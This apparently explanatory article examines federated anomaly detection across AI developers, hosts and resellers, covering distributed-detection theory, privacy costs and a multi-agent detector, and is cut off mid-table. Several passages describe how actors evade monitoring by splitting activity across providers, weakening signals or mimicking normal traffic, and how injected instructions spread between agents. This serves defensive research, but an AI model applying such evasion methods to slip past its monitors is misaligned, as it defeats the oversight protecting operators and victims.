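# Global federated anomaly detection for AI systems: how detection is split across parties and what it can catch

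## Who sees what, and how detection can be shared

In federated anomaly detection, several organisations look for unusual activity together while each keeps its raw records on its own machines. For AI systems, these organisations, or parties, are the developers that train models, the cloud companies that host them, the resellers that pass requests along, the businesses that run AI agents (programs in which a model plans and acts through software tools), and the victims when something goes wrong. An anomaly is activity that departs from an expected pattern. It may point to misuse, an attack or a malfunction, or it may be a harmless customer doing something odd. The methods draw on computer-security monitoring and federated learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train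 a shared model on data that stays on people's phones.

Suppose an intruder who breaks into company networks for money targets a manufacturer. The intruder buys access to developer A's model through a reseller and has it write scanning tools. To find a way around inside the manufacturer's network, the intruder then signs up with a small business that sells an AI agent. That agent runs on developer B's model, which a cloud company hosts.

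| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | The customer's account, payment and network address; the size and timing of each request | Usually no stored text of prompts or answers |
| Developer A | Prompts and answers, arriving under the reseller's account | Who paid, and from which address |
| Agent business | Its own customer's account, payment and prompts; the agent's commands | The requests to developer A |
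| Cloud host | Prompts and answers under the agent business's account, for as long as it keeps them | The business's end customer |
| Developer B | Whatever the host reports | Prompts, answers and customers |
| Manufacturer | Strange log-ins, copied files, damage | Whether any AI model played a part |

No party in the table knows the most important fact, that the reseller's customer and the agent business's customer are the same person. Linkage means establishing that records held by different parties concern the same actor or event, and no party here can do it alone.

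Company policies often determine who can see what. By default, the reseller OpenRouter stores data about each request, such as its length and latency, but not prompts or responses. The exceptions are for customers who opt in, suspected child abuse material, and certain models for which OpenRouter or the provider may keep text to prevent abuse. DuckDuckGo, which offers a chat service using several developers' models, removes users' IP addresses, so requests appear to the developers to come from DuckDuckGo. According to Amazon, its Bedrock service runs other companies' models in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, so the developers cannot see prompts or logs.

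How much the host keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the host stores prompts and outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review them, and does not pass them to Anthropic. It stores nothing for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, so an investigator who received a tip the next day would have no text to search. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged.

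Companies in a single supply chain can link some requests to the same end user. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, which the business makes by hashing a username or email address, turning it into an unreadable string. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards these codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that a developer can act against one abusive user without cutting off everyone behind the same account. But OpenAI doesn't require the codes, and an intruder who signs up with two email addresses gets two codes.

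The intruder above is invented, but a real one also divided work between AI providers. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking actor broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices (network firewalls) in over 55 countries with the help of at least two commercial AI providers, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). One provider's model did most of the planning and tool-writing. The actor used another for help inside networks already broken into, and once gave it a complete map of a victim's internal network with working credentials. Amazon's investigators could see how the actor used both because the actor had left attack plans, victim data and source code on a publicly accessible server. They attribute this visibility to the intruder's carelessness and mention no exchange of records between the AI providers. More careful actors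 spread their activity on purpose. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation campaigns (large-scale unauthorised collection of a model's outputs to train another) whose operators divided their requests among providers to avoid detection by any single one.

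### Scores, thresholds and errors

An anomaly detector scores each case, such as a conversation, an account's activity for a day, or one run of an agent, and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. In *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding*, Laridi, Palmer and Tam (2024) compute a typical score with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. They train it only on normal records, so it rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the size of the rebuilding error.

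A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal case, and misses when it lets an anomaly through. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases flagged, and the catch rate, or recall, is the share of anomalies flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Suppose two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches one anomaly with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches both anomalies but flags one of the three normal cases.

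AUROC sums up a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example there are six pairs of one anomaly and one normal case, the anomaly scores higher in five of them, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A good AUROC does not by itself make a detector usable, because somebody still has to choose the threshold and live with the alarms. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, make this choice explicit for a detector that watches groups of AI agents exchanging messages. They pick the threshold τ that solves

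maximise catch rate(τ), subject to false-alarm rate(τ) ≤ ρ

where ρ is the share of harmless work that operators will tolerate the detector blocking, 10% in most of their tests.

When anomalies are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true detections. In one dataset that Laridi and colleagues use, 492 of 284,807 credit-card transactions are anomalies. A detector that caught all of them at a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 2,843 normal transactions, nearly six for each anomaly. Misuse of AI models may well be rarer than the anomalies in this dataset.

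Matching against known attacks is a different technique, which flags anything on a list of things investigators have seen before, such as a network address or a malicious file. It produces few false alarms but misses whatever nobody has listed. *SECUREVENT* (Liang, 2026) illustrates this trade-off on 3,600 five-second windows of synthetic message traffic containing six planted attacks. Fixed rules caught 52.8% of the attack windows with no false alarms, while a detector trained on normal traffic caught all of them but also flagged 1.21% of normal windows. The rules mostly missed attacks, such as collusion, in which each message was permissible. Liang designed both the traffic and the attacks, so the figures are better evidence of the trade-off's direction than of its size. Matching also has limits against intrusions like the FortiGate ones, where the intruder relied on open-source tools that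 professional security testers also use. AWS therefore advises defenders to prioritize unusual log-ins and movements inside the network over lists of known indicators.

Some detectors in the research literature learn to recognise both known types of trouble and departures from normal behaviour. Yu and colleagues train theirs to do this with labelled examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Either kind of detection requires cases to learn from and a case to score, which is what matters for sharing.

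### By cases, by facts, by actor

How much the parties lose by keeping their records apart depends on where the divisions run.

In a split by cases, which engineers often call horizontal federated learning, each party holds complete cases of its own. For example, three businesses might run similar agents, each keeping full recordings of its own runs on its premises. Each business is short of examples, because an attack that one has met may be new to the other two. Yu and colleagues study this arrangement, with parties that hold separate sets of whole message graphs, one graph per task.

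In a split by facts, different parties hold different facts about the same case (the vertical form, in the same jargon). The reseller knows that the payment card is stolen. Developer A knows that the prompt asks for a tool to scan network addresses. Plenty of honest security testers send such prompts, and plenty of stolen cards pay for nothing worse than a subscription, but the combination deserves a look. Linkage is fairly easy in principle, since one request passed through both companies and they could stamp it with a common number. Conversations between agents of different companies raise the same difficulty when each company records only its own side. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that such interactions can produce failures which no single organisation's controls can reach. (They use "federated" for organisations that operate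 under agreed rules, which need not involve any joint training of detectors.)

In a split by actor, one actor's activity is spread across several parties, and each party may see a complete case that looks unremarkable. Suppose three developers each raise an alarm when one customer sends 1,000 requests an hour. An actor who sends 600 an hour to each stays well below every threshold while sending 1,800 in total. Combining the counts would expose the actor, but the developers would need to know which customer accounts belong to the same actor, who has good reason to hide this by using separate names, cards and addresses. The developers also can't link the accounts through a shared request number, because each request goes to only one developer.

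The intruder's case combines two of these divisions. The reseller and developer A hold different facts about the same requests, and the activity as a whole is split by actor between the reseller's channel and the agent business's channel. Fixing one division can leave the other in place.

### What the parties can exchange

Investigators' reports are the most familiar thing to share. After the FortiGate investigation, Amazon sent indicators of compromise to partners and published two network addresses with the dates it first and last saw each. A report can include context and judgement, such as a reasoned belief that two accounts belong to one person, but an investigator has to notice something before writing one.

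Fingerprints are short codes that parties compute from their records and compare instead of the records themselves. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from June 2026 or earlier, lists hash matching among the ways to detect known child abuse images, and OpenAI's safety identifier is a fingerprint of a person's login. A match can supply linkage, which makes fingerprints useful against a split by actor. With an ordinary hash, though, changing one character of the input changes the whole code, so a reworded prompt or a second email address produces no match. Ordinary hashes can also reveal the data behind them, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for the result among the codes, unless the parties mix in a secret key.

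Scores and votes convey how suspicious a party finds something, but not why. On the same older page, AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics, though not prompts or outputs, with model developers; the newer text has no such sentence. Parties can also use summaries of scores to agree on a common threshold without sharing any records. In the method of Laridi and colleagues, each party sends a server its number of test cases and the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of its rebuilding errors. The server uses these to work out where the errors of normal and anomalous records overlap, and sends back a set of, for example, 1,000 candidate thresholds in that range. Each party then reports how well every candidate works on its own records, and the server adopts the one with the best average result.

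A local-only detector learns from one party's records, while a pooled detector learns from all parties' records gathered in one place. A federated detector learns from all parties' records while each party keeps its own. In most research on federated detection, the parties share model updates, and the usual method is the federated averaging of McMahan and colleagues.

1. A server sends the current model, a list of numbers w(t), to the parties taking part.
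2. Each party k trains that model further on its own nₖ cases, for one or more passes, and obtains its own version wₖ(t+1).
3. Each party returns its version, and no cases, to the server.
4. The server takes the average, weighting each party by its share of the n cases in total:

w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

The next round starts from the result. Take three agent businesses with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 complete runs, and a toy detector with just two numbers: the weight it gives to a high rate of requests and the weight it gives to commands that touch passwords. All three start the round from (0.50, 0.20). Local training takes the largest business to (0.60, 0.20), the middle one to (0.40, 0.50) and the smallest, which has just suffered a password theft, to (0.90, 0.80). Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the new common model is

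request rate: 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57

passwords: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35

The largest business now gives more weight to password commands than it had learned to from its own records, without seeing the victim's logs. The weight the victim had learned has also fallen, from 0.80 to 0.35, because the victim holds only a tenth of the cases. Yu and colleagues reduce this effect by giving each domain (kind of work) the same total weight, whatever its size. With one business per domain, the averages would be 0.63 and 0.50.

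Averaging the internal numbers of separately trained neural networks can produce a useful network if they all started from the same numbers. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks had started from different random numbers, their average performed badly. When they had started from the same numbers, the average did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone, which is the reason for step 1. Averaging loses nothing compared with pooling the data if every party takes part and takes exactly one training step on all its cases, because the weighted average then equals the step that a pooled detector would have taken. The results diverge when parties take many steps between averages to save communication, and when they hold skewed data, meaning data whose make-up differs from party to party.

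Updates are safer to share than records, but they are not anonymous. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple word-counting model can show exactly which words a user typed. *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026), a paper on anomalies in server logs, likewise treats updates as "not inherently private". Sharing the numerical codes that language software computes from a text can also expose the text, since Yu and colleagues cite work that recovers nearly the original wording from them.

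Differential privacy puts a limit on such leaks. It requires enough random noise in whatever a party publishes that the result would look about the same with or without any one record. Formally, a procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised in 2025, explains that more noise gives more privacy but a less useful result. NIST slides show that privacy losses also add up over repeated releases, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 amount to ε = 1. A detector that parties retrain every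 week therefore steadily uses up its privacy allowance.

When privacy protection covers whole accounts instead of single records, no published count or average can depend much on any one account, so these statistics can't be used to single out an abusive account. The party that holds the account can still score it privately with the shared model.

### What averaging leaves out

Federated averaging has an obvious use in a split by cases. Its value for the intruder at the start is much less clear, and the reason lies in what the method minimises. McMahan and colleagues write the total error as

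f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(w)

where Fₖ is the average error over party k's own cases. Every case contributes one term, and every term belongs to one party. No term stands for "this customer at the reseller together with that customer at the agent business", so training puts no pressure on the model to recognise the pair. The finished detector then scores one case at a time at one party. McMahan and colleagues even count it as a privacy advantage that the server need not know which party an update came from.

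Federated training can still help detect activity divided across parties if the pieces share a recognizable trace, such as stock phrasing that an actor's software inserts into every request. A detector that has learned the phrase from one party's records can then flag it at another. If each piece looks ordinary, however, better detection of single cases will not help. Evaluations therefore need to address two separate questions, whether federated training improves detection of cases that are complete at one party and whether any form of sharing reveals patterns that exist only across parties, because a high AUROC on the first does not answer the second.

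No worldwide system of this kind appears to be in operation as of December 2026. The American agencies' advisory recommends correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, which would mean building one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, found an "immature information sharing ecosystem" in which developers often learn how customers use their models only if the businesses in between monitor that use and report it. Activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. The existing evidence comes from parts of such a system, which researchers have mostly tested one at a time, and from close analogues in banking, network security and older exchanges of threat information.

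## Theory: what is lost when parties send summaries instead of data

Radar engineers faced a version of this problem decades before AI companies did. Several sensors cover the same sky, but the link to headquarters is too slow to carry all their readings, so each sensor has to reduce its readings to a short message. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the classical theory of statistical tests to this case. Using that paper and later work, engineers can calculate how much detection accuracy is lost when sensors send summaries instead of data, provided the data meet the theory's assumptions.

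### The classical model

The world is in one of two states, normal (H₀) or anomalous (H₁). Each party makes an observation y, whose probability depends on the state, and sends a message from a short list, such as yes or no. A centre receives only these messages and decides which state the world is in. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews the version of this problem closest to monitoring, where the aim is the highest catch rate under a cap on false alarms.

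If one party held all the data, it would use the likelihood ratio:

L(y) = P(y | H₁) / P(y | H₀)

A pattern that appears in 6% of hostile accounts and 2% of ordinary ones has a likelihood ratio of 3. Flagging accounts whose ratio exceeds a threshold catches at least as many hostile accounts as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that, once we know whether an account is hostile, one party's observation doesn't help predict another's. The parties' ratios then multiply, so each party can send just its own ratio and the centre can compute exactly what a pooled detector would have computed. Information is lost when the parties have to round their ratios to a few possible messages.

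The best way to round, if observations are independent given the state, is for each party to compare its own ratio with a threshold. Tenney and Sandell proved this for two sensors, and Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, gives a general proof. Hold everyone else's rules fixed, and consider a party that has observed y and is choosing a message d. Let a₀(d) be the probability that the centre ends up wrong if the state is normal and the party sends d, and a₁(d) the same probability if the state is anomalous. The party wants to minimise

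P(H₀ | y) · a₀(d) + P(H₁ | y) · a₁(d)

By Bayes' rule, dividing by P(H₀ | y) turns this into

a₀(d) + L(y) · [P(H₁) / P(H₀)] · a₁(d)

For each message, this is a straight line in L(y). Two lines cross at most once, so one message is best below some value of L(y) and the other is best above it. The proof needs independence because a₀(d) and a₁(d) must be fixed numbers. If y also carried information about the other parties' messages, a₀(d) and a₁(d) would change with y, and the lines would no longer be straight.

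Finding the right thresholds is harder, because each one depends on all the others and on how the centre combines the votes. Viswanathan and Varshney count 168 sensible ways to combine yes/no votes from four parties, and 7,581 from five. Even identical parties sometimes do best with different thresholds, but Tsitsiklis reports that using the same threshold for all of them usually worsens performance only slightly. The centre then only needs to count votes, flagging the case if at least k of the N parties vote yes.

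### Ten parties and a weak signal

Suppose ten parties each measure one thing about an account, such as how fast it sends requests. For ordinary accounts, each measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For hostile accounts, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 1. The ten measurements are independent given the type of account.

| What the centre receives | Rule | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
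|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one party decides alone) | Flag above 2.30 | 1.1% | 7% |
| Ten votes | Vote yes above 0; flag at 9 votes | 1.1% | 34% |
| Ten votes | Vote yes above 0.52; flag at 7 votes | 1.1% | 41% |
| Ten measurements | Flag if their sum exceeds 2.30 × √10 | 1.1% | 59% |

The first voting rule is easy to check. Half of ordinary accounts measure above 0, so the chance of nine or ten yes votes is 11/1,024, or 1.07%. A hostile account measures above 0 with probability 0.788, which makes the catch rate

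0.788¹⁰ + 10 × 0.788⁹ × 0.212 ≈ 0.34

With pooled data, the sum of ten measurements has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. A hostile account raises the sum by 8, which is 2.53 standard deviations. The threshold is 2.30 standard deviations, so the detector catches 59% of hostile accounts.

Ten numbers are enough to get the pooled result without sharing anyone's logs, because each party's likelihood ratio here is exp(0.8y − 0.32), and multiplying the ratios amounts to adding the measurements. Most of the gap between 34% and 59% therefore comes from sending a verdict instead of a score. Slightly richer messages recover much of it, and Tsitsiklis cites numerical work in which four or five possible messages per party sometimes came very close to pooled performance. Adding parties also helps. If sixteen parties each vote yes when their measurement is above 0, and the alarm requires at least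 13 yes votes, they catch about 55% at the same false-alarm rate.

Parties can also make up for sending less detail by observing for longer. *Distributed Chernoff Test* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Marano, 2018) describes a test in which sensors keep collecting evidence until the network has enough to decide. As the penalty for each observation approaches zero, the test performs as well as the best test on pooled data, while each sensor communicates only about four times on average. The test assumes a fixed list of hypotheses with known probabilities.

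The route that messages take affects the accuracy of the final verdict. Reports about AI misuse often travel along a supply chain, from reseller to host to developer. Suppose each company combines its own observation with the verdict it has received, and passes on a single yes or no. With two companies, this works at least as well as sending both verdicts to a centre that has no data of its own. But long chains work badly. Tsitsiklis shows that if no single observation can count as overwhelming evidence, the last company's error rate stays above a fixed positive level however many companies join, whereas it falls exponentially with the number of companies if they all send their votes straight to a centre.

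### Evidence that exists only in pairs

Each of the ten parties saw a little of the anomaly, but in a split by actor, there may be no party that sees any of it. Suppose the earlier intruder has one account at the reseller and another at the agent business, and each company records whether its customer is active in each minute. Each account is active in a random half of all minutes, so each record looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Normally the two customers are unrelated and their records are independent. In the anomaly, one program drives both accounts, so the two records always match.

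Neither company can notice this alone, because the account it sees is active with probability 0.5 each minute, whether the two accounts belong to one intruder or to two strangers. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for both active and idle minutes, so exchanging scores or training better local detectors would not help. If the companies compare their records minute by minute, 20 minutes are enough. The intruder's accounts match every time, while strangers' accounts match 20 times in a row with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

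The method fails without linkage. If the records have lost their time stamps, the companies can compare only how many of the same 20 minutes were active. The intruder's totals always match, but strangers' totals also match 12.5% of the time. Longer records barely help, because the chance of a matching total over n minutes shrinks only as 1/√(πn), and reaching one in a million would take about 600,000 years of records. Rough time stamps restore much of the evidence. If the companies compare totals for seven separate 20-minute periods, strangers match on all seven about once in two million. If the two records cover different minutes, comparing them provides no evidence, because they are unrelated fair coin flips in both states.

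The companies also need to know which accounts to compare. With 10 million customers each, they have 10¹⁴ possible pairs, and about 95 million pairs of strangers would match for 20 minutes by chance. Over 47 minutes, the expected number of chance matches falls below one. The companies can therefore search for linked accounts without knowing the links in advance, but only if they exchange minute-by-minute activity for every customer, which is close to the raw data they wanted to keep to themselves. Real customers would require even longer records, because people in one time zone tend to work and sleep at the same hours.

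Even with linked records, a short summary loses most of the evidence. Bounhar, Sarkiss and Wigger (2026), in *Distributed Detection under Stringent Resource Constraints*, study messages whose length grows more slowly than the number of observations. Their result implies that with such messages, in a problem like the two coins, the false-alarm rate at a given catch rate cannot fall exponentially as observations accumulate. A year of records is therefore little better than a day's if the companies still exchange the same few bits.

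Dependence between the parties also makes good rules hard to find. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two parties observe the same value, from 1 to 4, with higher values being stronger evidence of an anomaly. If each party reports only whether the value is above a threshold, the centre cannot tell all four values apart. If one party reports whether the value is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can work out the value. The second party's message looks absurd as a verdict on the anomaly, and it is useful only when combined with the first party's message.

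When threshold rules no longer suffice, there are far more rules to consider. Two parties that can each observe 20 different things have 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of threshold rules, but about 1.1 trillion pairs of rules of any kind. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) proved that the problem of choosing the rules is NP-complete, so no method solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds for two parties with one-bit messages, even when pooled data would reveal the anomaly with certainty. The result concerns worst cases, and the two coins show that some dependent problems are easy. Tsitsiklis and Athans therefore advise letting parties send more than they strictly need to, because redundant messages can save a great deal of computation.

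### Rare anomalies among millions of accounts

The catch rates above are for a single account, but a monitoring system tests every account. Suppose 100 of 10 million accounts are hostile, and a pooled detector catches 59% of hostile accounts and falsely flags 1% of ordinary ones. It flags 59 hostile accounts and 99,999 ordinary ones, so about one alarm in 1,700 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

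If the threshold were raised enough to get down to 59 false alarms, the ten-party detector would catch only about 3 of the 100. It would need a false-alarm rate of about six in a million, which means raising the threshold from 2.30 to 4.38 standard deviations. With 33 independent measurements per account instead of ten, the detector would catch 59% again at the stricter threshold. In this example, rarity therefore roughly triples the evidence needed, which might mean watching each account for three or four times as long.

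Ermis and Saligrama (2008), in *Distributed Detection in Sensor Networks with Limited Range Multi-Modal Sensors*, compare ways of setting thresholds when there are many tests. With a fixed threshold, false alarms grow in proportion to the number of tests. Dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests prevents that, but misses many anomalies. They prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adapts to the data:

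1. For each of m accounts, compute the probability that an ordinary account would look at least as suspicious.
2. Sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last position i at which the probability is no more than (i / m) · γ, and flag the accounts up to that point.

If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged accounts is then at most γ. Parties need to exchange messages only about accounts that look suspicious, so the traffic does not grow with the total number of accounts. But the procedure cannot make up for weak evidence. With γ at 10% and 10 million accounts, a lone suspicious account would be flagged only if its probability were one in a hundred million or less. In the ten-party example, the procedure would usually flag no accounts.

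Recruiting more parties helps only if the actor is active at them. If a hostile account shows its shift of 0.8 at just one of the ten parties, a test on the sum of all ten measurements catches it 2% of the time. The affected party alone would catch it 7% of the time, because the other nine measurements add only noise. Ermis and Saligrama prove a general limit of this kind, showing that if only a fixed number of sensors can observe each object, enlarging the network does not drive the errors to zero. A worldwide federation could therefore be worse than a small one at finding an actor who uses two services, unless the centre first works out which two.

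### Few bits and an unknown signal

Real parties rarely know exactly what to look for. A more realistic model spreads n records evenly over m parties and gives each record d measurements. An anomaly moves the averages by a small amount in some unknown direction, and by the same amount at every party. Let ρ be the length of that shift. A pooled detector can find it reliably once ρ² reaches about √d / n, ignoring constant factors, while a party working alone on its share of the records needs m times as much. Szabó, Vuursteen and van Zanten (2022), in *Optimal distributed composite testing in high-dimensional Gaussian models with 1-bit communication*, proved that if each party sends one bit, the best possible threshold is

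ρ² ≈ √(d · min(m, d)) / n

With ten parties and 100 measurements per record, voting takes about 3.2 times as many records as pooling to detect the same shift, and a lone party takes ten times as many.

*Optimal High-Dimensional and Nonparametric Distributed Testing under Communication Constraints* (2022) extends this result to messages of b bits. In the example with ten parties, messages of up to about 32 bits are no better than a vote, again ignoring constants. Beyond that, the penalty shrinks in proportion to d/b and disappears when b reaches d, here 100 bits. The parties can do better by agreeing on random numbers in advance, so that their messages all describe the same randomly chosen combinations of measurements. Longer messages then start to help at about 10 bits, and at 50 bits the parties need about 1.4 times as many records as a pooled detector, compared with twice as many without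 the shared numbers.

One hundred bits is 13 bytes, which any company can easily send. These bounds therefore matter mainly when a law or contract lets a company share only a verdict. The loss is then moderate, and companies still detect anomalies better by voting than by working alone.

### What privacy noise adds

Privacy can cost far more than brevity. Pensia, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints*, study the strict version of differential privacy in which each contributor adds noise to its own record before anyone else sees it. With two fully known alternatives, limiting each message to one bit barely changes the number of records needed. With noise, for ε up to 1, the number grows in proportion to

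1 / (ε² · t²)

where t is the largest gap, over all possible events, between an event's probabilities in the two states. Halving ε quadruples the number of records.

With randomised response at ε = 1, each of the ten parties reports its true vote with probability 73% and the opposite vote otherwise. This noise lowers the catch rate of the 9-of-10 rule from 34% to 7%, no better than one party alone. Getting back to 34% would take about 50 parties at ε = 1 and about 4,300 at ε = 0.1.

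Adding noise for privacy most affects the detection of rare but telling clues. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a campaign's requests and never in ordinary traffic. Without noise, 300 requests give a 95% chance of finding it, with no false alarms. At ε = 1, the noise makes the phrase seem to appear in 27% of ordinary requests, and reaching a 95% catch rate with 5% false alarms takes about 100,000 requests. Pensia and colleagues show that the number of records needed with privacy can be the square of the number needed without it, up to constant factors. They also find that for some pairs of distributions, loosening privacy by raising ε over a wide range leaves the number of records needed about the same.

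A federation of companies can often avoid the worst of this, because each company already holds its customers' records and needs to add noise only to the totals it publishes. For example, if a company counts how many of 10,000 accounts were active in a given minute, at ε = 0.1, adding noise once to the total gives an error with a standard deviation of about 14. Adding noise to each account's record instead would give an error of about 1,000 in the total.

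Totals don't help with the two coins, however, because the evidence is in particular pairs of accounts. If both companies add noise to every minute of activity at ε = 1, the intruder's accounts appear to agree in 61% of minutes instead of all of them. Catching half of such pairs with a false-alarm rate of one in a million then takes about 500 minutes instead of 20. Over those minutes, the privacy loss adds up to as much as ε = 500, which gives practically no protection. Adding noise therefore suits anomalies that show up in totals, but evidence about a single actor spread over several parties needs another safeguard, such as encrypted comparison of records.

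### Where AI usage data break the assumptions

The likelihood ratio requires the probability of each observation under the anomaly, which nobody knows for a kind of misuse that has not happened yet. In the model with 100 measurements per record, a detector that doesn't know the direction of the shift needs about ten times as many records as one that does, even with pooled data. Splitting the data can add to this penalty. In a related model where the signal is a curve of unknown smoothness, Szabó and colleagues found that the penalty for not knowing the smoothness grows with log n when the data are distributed, but only with log log n when they are pooled. For a million records, log n is about 14 and log log n is about 2.6.

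An adversary can also respond to the detector, whereas the theory assumes that the anomaly stays fixed while the parties tune their thresholds. In the ten-party example, an actor that halves the shift at every party, from 0.8 to 0.4, cuts the pooled catch rate from 59% to 15%. The actor may have to give up half its output to do this, or none if it opens twice as many accounts. A campaign that imitates ordinary traffic closely enough produces no shift to detect.

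Independence also fails in ordinary times, because customers of many companies change their behaviour at once when a developer releases a new model or a prompt goes viral. If an ordinary account's ten measurements have a pairwise correlation of just 0.2, the pooled detector's false-alarm rate rises from 1.1% to about 8.5%, because errors that would have cancelled out now add up.

Drift has a similar effect. Suppose ordinary use grows over a few months, raising every party's average by 0.2 standard deviations. A single party's false-alarm rate rises from 1.1% to 1.8%, which its analysts might not notice. The pooled detector's rate rises to 4.8%, because it adds up the small shifts from all ten parties and cannot distinguish heavier use from an attack. With 10 million accounts, that means about 370,000 additional false alarms until the parties recalibrate.

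## Experiments on AI systems: federated detectors against pooled ones

Theory shows how much accuracy a detector can lose by relying on a vote or a noisy total when the data fit the theory's assumptions, but few researchers have measured this loss on AI systems. The most thorough attempt so far is FGLGuard, a detector for teams of AI agents that Yu and colleagues published in September 2026. They report that it outperforms a detector trained on all the parties' pooled records. That would be surprising, because pooling gives a detector more information, so their comparison needs a close look.

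### How FGLGuard scores a team of agents

When several agents work on a task together, an attack on one can spread to the others through their messages. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this on chains of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions. After they planted malicious instructions in some agents, the attack success rate rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds. Their defence treats the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and trains a neural network to find the compromised agents. Blocking flagged agents' outgoing messages lowered the final rate to 27.5%.

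This defence needs labelled records in one place. FGLGuard lets several operators train a similar network while each keeps its own records. It scores a run, meaning one team's work on one task, in four steps:

1. A ready-made language encoder turns each message into 384 numbers.
2. Each agent starts with a description, which is the average of the numbers for its own messages over the last three rounds.
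3. The network updates each agent's description using those of the agents that write to it.
4. After two updates, the network gives each agent a risk score between 0 and 1.

The update for agent j in step 3 is

h′ⱼ = σ( Σᵢ αᵢⱼ · W hᵢ ), where αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

Both sums run over the agents that write to j. Here hᵢ is agent i's current description, W is a grid of learned weights, and σ is a fixed curve. The network computes eᵢⱼ from the two agents' descriptions and recent messages, and a higher value gives agent i more influence. If two agents write to j, with values of 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

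An agent whose own words look harmless may be acting on a malicious message, so before releasing an agent's answer, FGLGuard takes the highest score among that agent and the agents that send it messages. If this score reaches the threshold, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the answer, and FGLGuard scores the new version. In one test, 6 of 74 rewritten answers passed.

For training, each run has a label, safe or unsafe, and every agent in the run inherits it. Each operator adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

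Σ error(score, label) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ(r)‖²

where θ(r) is the shared model at the start of the round and μ is 0.01. The second term, known as a proximal term, penalises an operator for moving away from the shared model. The penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it mainly restrains operators whose records pull hardest in their own direction, such as those that have never had an unsafe run. The server then combines the operators' models by federated averaging, giving each kind of work the same total weight.

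The server sets a common threshold under the false-alarm budget described earlier, using runs that each operator has kept out of training. Each operator scores its own runs and sends only the scores and labels. On the largest benchmark, the operators hold back 160 runs in total, about 88 of them safe, so a 10% budget allows eight false alarms. With so few runs, the false-alarm rate on new traffic could easily be higher than 10%. Yu and colleagues checked this on six sets of harmless tasks with a 5% budget, and FGLGuard blocked between 0% and 5% of runs.

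### Results with four similar operators

Yu and colleagues tested FGLGuard on three collections of agent behaviour. For Agent-SafetyBench, they had teams of four small GPT-5 nano agents attempt 2,000 tasks, and a judge model labelled the results. R-Judge consists of 568 human-labelled records. AgentDojo, which supplied 239 runs, hides an attacker's instructions in the material that agents read, and a program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The researchers randomly split the training runs among four simulated operators, so each operator got 400 runs from Agent-SafetyBench.

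| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic attacks elsewhere | 0.512 | 0.630 | 0.605 |
| Local-only | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
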